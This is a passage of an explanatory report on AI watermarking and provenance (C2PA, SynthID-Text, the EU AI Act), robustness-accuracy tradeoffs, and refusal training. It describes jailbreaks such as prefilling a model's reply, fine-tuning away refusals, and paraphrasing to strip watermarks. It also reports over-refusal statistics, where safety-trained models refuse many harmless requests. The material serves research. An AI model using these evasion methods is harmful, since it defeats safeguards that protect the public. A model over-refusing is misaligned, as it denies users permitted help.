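Signed metadata avoids this problem. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and camera makers and photo-editing programs use it as well as AI companies. In outline, labelling a picture takes four steps:

1. The program that made the picture computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if anything in the picture changes.
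2. It writes a record containing the hash and statements about the picture's origin, such as the name of the tool and the time.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only the provider holds.
4. It attaches the record and signature to the file, with a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms who owns the matching public key.

To check the label, a program recomputes the hash and uses the public key to verify the signature. If someone has altered the picture, its hash no longer matches the record, and if they have altered the record, the signature fails. Creating a new signature in the provider's name requires the private key. The checker needs only the public key, so making it public doesn't help a forger. Anthropic offers its file checker free to everyone.

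The label doesn't reduce picture quality, because it is stored separately from the picture data. That also makes it easy to lose. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, and converting or re-saving a file can also drop the label. As long as most honest pictures have no label, a viewer can't treat a missing one as a sign of tampering. If nearly every camera and program signed its files, a missing label would be stronger evidence of tampering, but people who remove metadata to protect their privacy would then look suspicious.

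A valid signature also proves only who signed the record. Someone can display an AI-made picture on a screen and photograph it with a signing camera, and the misleading photograph will carry a valid signature.

### Logs of past outputs

Plain text can't hold metadata. A provider could instead keep a log of everything its models write, and search the log when someone submits a suspicious text. This doesn't alter the output, and there is no mark to remove, so an attacker has to rewrite the text until it no longer resembles any entry in the log.

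How much rewriting it takes to evade a search of stored outputs depends on how loosely the search matches. An exact search fails after one changed word, while a looser one tolerates edits, including malicious ones, which makes piggyback forgery possible again. But a provider that stored the full text could see which words had changed, which a watermark detector can't do.

Loose matching also produces false positives, which increase with the size of the log. If an unrelated text has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any given entry, a search through 100 billion entries has about a 10% chance of a false match. False matches are more likely for short or formulaic texts, because different people do write the same thing.

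Storage is probably a smaller problem than privacy. A service that writes a billion 4-kilobyte answers a day would add 4 terabytes to its log daily. That log would hold medical advice, draft contracts and anything else users had asked for. Storing only fingerprints (condensed descriptions of each output) exposes less, but anyone who can search them can still confirm that a particular text came from the model.

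The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) makes logging and fingerprinting optional and treats them as insufficient on their own. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft required logging "where necessary". A provider that keeps a log must confine it to outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. A check of the log may therefore miss an AI-generated text whose entry has been deleted.

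### Effects on the model's answers

The largest published test of a text watermark's effect on quality comes from Google DeepMind, which described its SynthID-Text scheme in *Nature* in 2024. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates for the next word from the model's own probabilities, and a keyed function of the preceding words picks one. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 75% and "large" 25%. If the function favours "big", the program chooses it unless both draws are "large", so its probability rises to about 94%. If the function favours "large", the program chooses "big" only when both draws are "big", so its probability falls to about 56%. The two cases average to the original 75%. The full scheme runs several rounds of this, like a knockout tournament, and the detector checks whether a text contains unusually many favoured words.

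DeepMind watermarked some of the answers its chatbot Gemini gave to users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unmarked answers. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

A test of this size is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because few everyday requests lead to them, and about truthfulness, because a user may approve of a confident mistake. The users also didn't try to remove the watermark, so the test doesn't measure how well it resists removal. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

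Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, looked for changes that user ratings could miss. They tested two watermarks, KGW and Gumbel, on four small models with safety training, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. Scott Aaronson proposed Gumbel in 2022, and it belongs to the same family as SynthID-Text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all four models scored lower with either watermark, and KGW lowered scores more.

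The effects on safety varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers, while their rate of over-refusal stayed at 0.4%. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel) but gave more unsafe answers (up 1.2% and 3.9%). Phi-3-Mini appeared to become safer, mostly because it refused more requests of all kinds. Its over-refusals rose 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel.

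The Gumbel results are puzzling because, averaged over all possible keys, the scheme leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. But a developer uses only one key or a few. If the scheme computes its "random" numbers from only the last few tokens, and every answer follows the same formatting tokens, it may use the same numbers at the start of every answer. The first word or two can decide whether a model refuses, so this might explain why the scheme pushes one model towards refusing and another away from it. If so, better implementation could remove much of the effect.

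Verma and colleagues propose a different remedy, Alignment Resampling. The model writes two to four watermarked answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best. This brought scores back to the unmarked level or above it, and the watermark remained easy to detect because every candidate carried it. Choosing the most fluent candidate instead did not help much. The standard Gumbel scheme gives the same answer each time to the same prompt, so Verma and colleagues had to add randomness, and their version no longer preserves the model's probabilities exactly.

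Resampling multiplies the computation needed for generation by two to four and adds the computation needed for scoring. An unwatermarked model would also do better if a reward model chose the best of four answers, so resampling compensates for the loss without eliminating it. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran them at a temperature of 1.0, which makes output more random than it is in many deployed systems. They found appreciable damage at temperatures above 0.6.

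These drawbacks became a public argument in August 2026, when Anthropic announced its watermark. Critics said that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). A watermark doesn't have to make writing worse, since it can leave the average output unchanged. But the results from small models suggest that the loss of quality depends on more than length, and user ratings can't settle the question for large models. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, and doesn't mention refusals.

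Watermarking can also conflict with users' control over the model. Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

### Watermarks in open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a watermark that is applied by the code for choosing words. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the mark in the weights. A model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The scheme adds a small random number to each score, drawn once from a normal distribution and then fixed, so the model slightly favours some tokens in everything it writes. These numbers are the key. To check a text, the detector adds up the key's numbers for all the distinct tokens in it. The total is near zero for unmarked text and clearly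 positive for marked text. About 300 tokens are enough to detect the mark.

Removing the mark provably takes a much larger change than adding it. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the numbers added to the scores form a vector with n entries, and its length is proportional to √n. To undo the mark, an attacker has to move the scores back in a specific direction they don't know. A random change of length L moves the scores only about L/√n in any given direction, so the attacker needs a change roughly √n times as long as the developer's. For a vocabulary of 50,000, √n is about 224. The exact theorem is weaker by a logarithmic factor and doesn't specify the constants, but a change on this scale should ruin the model's writing.

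In experiments on two older Meta models, OPT-6.7B and OPT-1.3B, the marked versions wrote about as well as the originals. The strongest attack tested, which randomly changed the model's parameters, cut the detection rate to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

The mark has almost no effect on quality for the honest user, but removing it ruins the model for an attacker who doesn't know the original scores. The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original is the marked model itself, with equal uncertainty in every direction. An attacker who has an unmarked copy can restore it, and one who knows that models of this design normally have no such added numbers can delete them. The proof for detection from text also covers only attackers who change just these numbers in the last layer.

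Fine-tuning is a more realistic threat than random changes because it can alter the weights while keeping the model useful. Christ and colleagues cite an earlier finding that another kind of weight watermark, learned by training on marked text, did not survive fine-tuning. Users of open models often fine-tune them for ordinary reasons. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the text, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem still applies.

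### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

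The code of practice is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it must show that they have equally adequate means, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. About 190 organisations had signed by August. The code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, because neither is good enough alone. Plain text needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. Text longer than 200 tokens must be watermarked even though detection may be less reliable. Providers must offer a free detector, but they may limit the text detector to verified experts until the technology improves. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their watermark detectors interoperable in some form.

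Marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning and, for text, paraphrasing and repeated translation. Providers must also test them against deliberate removal and forgery. Taken literally, these robustness requirements exceed what anyone knows how to build. Paraphrasing already defeats many text watermarks, and the impossibility theorem rules out a mark that withstands every capable attacker. But the Act requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art, and the code sets no maximum error rate. Regulators must therefore decide how much robustness is feasible at any given time.

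The code's aims exceed known methods most clearly for forgery of plain text. Providers have to measure whether their marks reveal tampering that misrepresents where content came from. An image's signature can reveal this, at least until someone strips it and leaves only the watermark. Plain text has no signature, so its watermark has to both survive paraphrasing and expose a small malicious edit. The attacks by Pang and colleagues show that the usual robust watermarks can't do both.

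Open-source systems must also comply with Article 50. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model developers to build watermarks into the model itself, but the operations a watermark should survive are all changes to the output and don't include fine-tuning.

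## When robustness must lower accuracy in a classifier

Some of the oldest arguments that robustness must make a model less useful come from image recognition. They are relevant to AI safeguards because a filter, or a model trained to refuse, is also a classifier. It sorts requests into harmless and harmful, and an attacker tries to get a harmful request classified as harmless.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

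An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual setup, the attacker knows the model's weights and may change each colour value in a photograph by at most ε. A common limit is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attacker has altered every image. Here standard accuracy measures usefulness, and robust accuracy measures tamper-resistance.

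The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted alteration that most increases the model's error on each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary model scored 92.2% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%. Training on a half-and-half mixture of altered and unaltered images gave 84.7% standard accuracy and 37.6% robust accuracy, trading some robustness for standard accuracy.

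### A case where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for some data no classifier can avoid this loss. (Fawzi and colleagues had already shown a similar tradeoff for particular families of classifiers.) In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
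- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier should therefore rely on the weak features to get the highest standard accuracy, because the reliable feature matches the label only 95% of the time.

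Suppose the attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to flip x₁, which is always +1 or −1. But shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which gives them the same distribution as the other class's weak features. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on them falls from over 99% to under 1%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

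δp / (1 − p)

For a classifier with 99% standard accuracy, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%. To see why, consider the 5% of ordinary examples in which x₁ points to the wrong label and the weak features to the right one. A classifier that makes errors on at most 1% of all examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must side with the weak features at least 80% of the time. Under attack, the weak features disagree with x₁ in 95% of examples, and now x₁ is right. The classifier still sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 20% of these examples right, which is 19% of the total. (The full proof shows that the remaining 5% can't raise the limit.)

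At 96% standard accuracy the bound is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using x₁ alone. More data or a larger model would not help, since the theorem applies even to the best possible classifier. The tradeoff is necessary only for data like this. It disappears if the reliable feature is always right, and it weakens if the attacker can't reverse the weak features. If the attacker could shift each weak feature by only 0.01, their average would still have the right sign about 98% of the time.

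### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, for the attacker to push them across.

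This equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove that the two errors conflict. Whether they do depends on how much room the data leaves for moving the boundary. In an example from the same paper, the inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

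The TRADES training method minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty for classifying an image and its altered version differently. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced standard accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it again to 5 added only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy by another 5 points.

### Are real images far enough apart?

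In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They found gaps of at least three times the limit in three other datasets, after excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of them.

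If classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for attacks smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves a photograph of a cat by less than r leaves it within r of the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is consistent with this because, in their data, the classes overlap and the attacker can shift features by as much as the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image recognition is not inherent and comes from current training methods.

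The existence proof is sound, but it doesn't help much with building the classifier, because that would require knowing every possible picture of a cat. The distance test is also easy to pass, because two CIFAR-10 images count as 0.21 apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets, not everything a camera might produce.

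Their experiments give more direct evidence that training methods are part of the cause. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was right on about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so its robustness failed to generalise. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one method's standard accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. Since dropout improved both, a necessary tradeoff between them could not have accounted for the original loss. Dropout was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where TRADES improved on both measures but two other methods lost a little robust accuracy.

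### Too little data

Failure to generalise could also mean that robust classifiers need more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple case in which each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. With suitable settings, one labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. For robust accuracy at that level, the required number n satisfies

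c₁ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ε²√d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. For a fixed attack limit, the need for data therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, whatever the learning algorithm. But the tradeoff is only temporary, since enough data gives a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

The extra data is not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which every feature has one of two values, similar to the black and white pixels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Rounding each pixel to black or white erases small alterations, so one example is again enough. This may explain why researchers made faster progress on MNIST than on colour photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

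### Models that are too small

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that robustness can require a much larger model. Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L can't be fooled by a tiny alteration. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they showed that a model with P parameters that closely fits n training examples of dimension d must have

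L ≥ √(nd / P)

A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but its L is then at least √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters. The proof assumes noisy labels, a model whose training error is below the noise level, and data spread out as is typical in high-dimensional spaces. A developer could avoid the bound by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise.

For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet models in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that for more general data, it may be enough for the number of parameters to grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

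The law also concerns how smoothly a model fits its training data, not its robust accuracy on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for arbitrary data, but its lower bound on L grows only as n^(1/d). When d is in the hundreds, n^(1/d) is barely more than 1 for any realistic dataset, so the bound rules out very little.

### What has happened as data and models grew

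The four explanations predict different things:

| Source of the lost accuracy | With more data | With larger models |
|---|---|---|
| The most useful features are easy to reverse | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Too little data | Loss shrinks and eventually disappears | No help without more data |
| Models too small | Required size increases | Loss can shrink |
| Poor training methods | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

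In 2018, a leading CIFAR-10 model had 87% standard accuracy and 47% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy against a stronger set of attacks. Both numbers rose, so most of the standard accuracy lost in 2018 was not necessary for that level of robustness. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and its newest robust models date from 2024. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

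| Dataset | Attack limit | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap arises because the best ordinary models use better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models of the same architecture, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CAFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include old models, and the gap has been narrowing. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time, and those from 2024 averaged 14 points below. But newer models often combine more data, more parameters and better methods, so we can't tell from the trend which explanation is right.

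Scaling experiments vary these factors separately. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images. More data and larger models both improved robustness, and with good synthetic images it was most efficient to increase the two at about the same rate. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

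*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Using ten times more data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were random noise, masks, blurring and changes of style. These are much weaker than searching for the changes most likely to fool each model, so model size may matter less against a deliberate attacker.

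The predicted ceiling of 90% may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fitted their original label. For example, people didn't recognise some attacked pictures of horses as horses. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would therefore sometimes have to give an answer that people would reject. The finding is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between existing photographs, because an attacker can create new images that are ambiguous.

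Even a small loss of accuracy can be hard to justify in practice. As Yang and colleagues point out, a self-driving car mostly encounters ordinary street signs and rarely adversarial ones, so its designers may prefer a more accurate classifier to a more robust one.

### What carries over to language models

The argument from overlap applies most directly to safety filters. A classifier can be both robust and accurate only if there is a gap between the classes, and there is no gap when a researcher and an attacker type the same question, as in the earlier example. If a filter sees only the text, adding data, using a larger model or changing the threshold can't remove that tradeoff.

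Other requests resemble the model of Tsipras and colleagues. A filter might learn that technical vocabulary, a polite tone and a stated purpose are weak signs of a harmless request. Together they may predict intent well on everyday traffic, but an attacker can easily imitate all of them. The developer then needs a feature that is harder to fake, such as a verified identity. In the theorem, raising the reliability of x₁ from 95% to 99% raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 99% for a classifier that is 99% accurate. The example is artificial, but it suggests that one better source of information could help more than further training on the same text.

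Many harmful requests don't overlap with harmless ones. Someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe in code, or adds a string of meaningless characters, is still asking for a nerve agent recipe, and a careful reader would see that. A filter that misses the request is like an image classifier fooled by a slightly altered photograph. The theorems don't imply that fixing this failure must make the filter less useful to harmless users, although the slow progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that fixing it may be difficult.

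The distance measures used for image classifiers don't carry over to chatbots. Image researchers limit the attacker to small changes in each colour value, and Yang and colleagues warn that these cover only a small portion of possible attacks. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt or spread it over several messages, and changing a single word can make a harmless request harmful. But the model must still understand the disguised request well enough to give a useful answer, a constraint that is absent from the image tests.

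## Refusal training: lost reasoning and refused harmless requests

A developer can train a model to refuse in two main ways. In supervised training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights to make those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each request, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods change the model's replies, but neither requires removing information from the model. A model that contains the information needed to make a weapon but refuses to provide it satisfies the training as well as one that lacks the information.

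An attacker can therefore often recover the suppressed answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with 85% when the attacker wrote the opening words of its reply.

Models also need very little training to start refusing. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on only ten examples. Its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful, so it presumably knew most of that already.

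Developers can also change refusals late in a model's development. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening when tested with separate classifiers switched off. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, which matters most for open-weight models.

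### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that refusal training can badly damage a model's ability in mathematics and science, which suggests that it changes more than the choice of reply. They studied three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. All three came from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, but had learned to reason from different data.

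The researchers fine-tuned each model with five passes through 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. Each DirectRefusal example has a short, fixed line of thought followed by a flat refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of reasoning. They then asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. The table also shows accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

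| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | GPQA accuracy | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | GPQA accuracy | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-32B | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA accuracy | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |
| LIMO-32B | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

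Huang and colleagues also gave s1.1-32B two mathematics tests. Its average score over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The original chat model had scored 40.8%, so DirectRefusal left the model with a lower score than it had before it learned to reason.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek-32B lost only 1 point with the same data, or two questions out of 198, though it also became only a little safer. They suggest that SafeChain suited DeepSeek-32B because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. If so, part of the lost reasoning ability comes from the style of the training text and not from learning to refuse.

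### Training on the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested this explanation. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model restates each safety example in its own words before being trained on it. A filter replaces a restatement with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task.

They tried it on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The examples in STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which are other safety datasets, include reasoning about whether a request is harmful.

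| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the loss for two datasets, but the models still scored 9 to 16 points below the original model. Xie and colleagues also trained on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied how many the model had rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, and the trained model's answers to mathematics problems became more like the original model's.

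This is good evidence that the text matters, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. A model that has stopped reasoning properly will write different answers, so low similarity may result from the damage rather than cause it. Rewriting DirectRefusal also changes its short, fixed line of thought, and training on such short reasoning could itself harm a reasoning model.

In some cases, models that recovered reasoning also became less resistant to attack. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2% when DirectRefusal was rewritten in the model's own words. For the 32-billion-parameter version, rewriting raised the reasoning score from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% for the original model, but lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%. Much of this drop is hard to see in the safety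 average because the other prompts are easier to refuse.

In one experiment, refusal training did not reduce reasoning scores. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With rewritten examples, s1.1-7B scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety, both better than before refusal training. The same procedure with the original examples left all three safety scores unchanged, which suggests that this training had hardly any effect. The comparison between the two datasets is therefore uninformative, but the first result still shows that a loss of reasoning is not inevitable.

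### Removing the conflict from each training step

Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid training on unfamiliar text, because the model learns mostly from answers it has written itself. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for assessing in its reasoning whether a request is harmful, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer that matches its assessment, and offering safe help where it can. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, although GPT-4o does the grading. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for rewards that a simple deterministic function can compute, such as a reward for getting a sum right.

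Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, the program computes two gradients, which are lists of numbers giving the change in the weights that each goal calls for. Call them s for safety and r for reasoning. If their inner product s·r is negative, the safety change would harm reasoning, so the program replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) r

This removes the part of s that opposes r and keeps the rest. For example, if the safety gradient includes two units of change in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that harms it, the program makes only the first change.

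Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss of reasoning is at most a sum of terms, one for each step, that are proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore cuts this limit by about half, if the steps are otherwise similar in size. The proof assumes that reasoning performance changes smoothly with the weights. It doesn't guarantee that the model becomes safer, because none of the safety change remains if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

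Three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept much of their ability after refusal training, as measured by average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge before and after.

| Model size | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
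| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

The average loss in score is close to zero, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test. Removing the gradient correction lowered that model's scores by only 1 to 2.5 points on the two tests reported, so the correction can't account for most of the improvement over earlier methods. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

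Much of the remaining loss of usefulness comes from refusing harmless requests. On three tests of over-refusal, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 47.7% after safety training. Sun and colleagues then added harmless requests to the training data and rewarded useful answers to them, which lowered the rate to 22.3%. Safety on two sets of harmful prompts fell slightly, from 99.0% to 96.1%. The reasoning scores in the table appear to belong to the version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests, since its safety scores match those in the table. A developer who looked only at mathematics and coding scores would have missed the increase in refusals.

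### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

To measure over-refusal, researchers send a model harmless prompts and count how many it declines. The result depends largely on which prompts they choose. Sun and colleagues' final model refused 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 18% in a second set and 39% in a third. XSTest, a common benchmark, uses questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to "kill" a computer process. These rates don't measure how often ordinary users would be refused, because few ordinary questions sound dangerous.

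Models refuse more harmless requests when all their safety training examples end in refusal. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on harmless XSTest prompts. It answered all of them before safety training, but only half after training on DirectRefusal. R1-ACT contains both harmful and harmless requests, and a model trained on the full dataset answered 81%, while one trained on just ten of its harmful examples answered 44%. These models had learned to associate the style of a safety assessment with refusing, and the harmless examples weakened that association.

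Companies report far lower figures for finished models. The table shows both kinds of error for four Anthropic models. Its figures come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025); the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*; and *Section 8*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
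|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

Anthropic has changed its tests over time, so the last two rows are the safest to compare. Mythos Preview refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6 and gave more harmful answers, as a more lenient model would. But almost all of the extra harmful answers concerned illegal drugs, where it failed more than a quarter of the time. A general shift towards leniency would probably have affected more topics.

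Later models show both patterns. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly at a high rate and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. However, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

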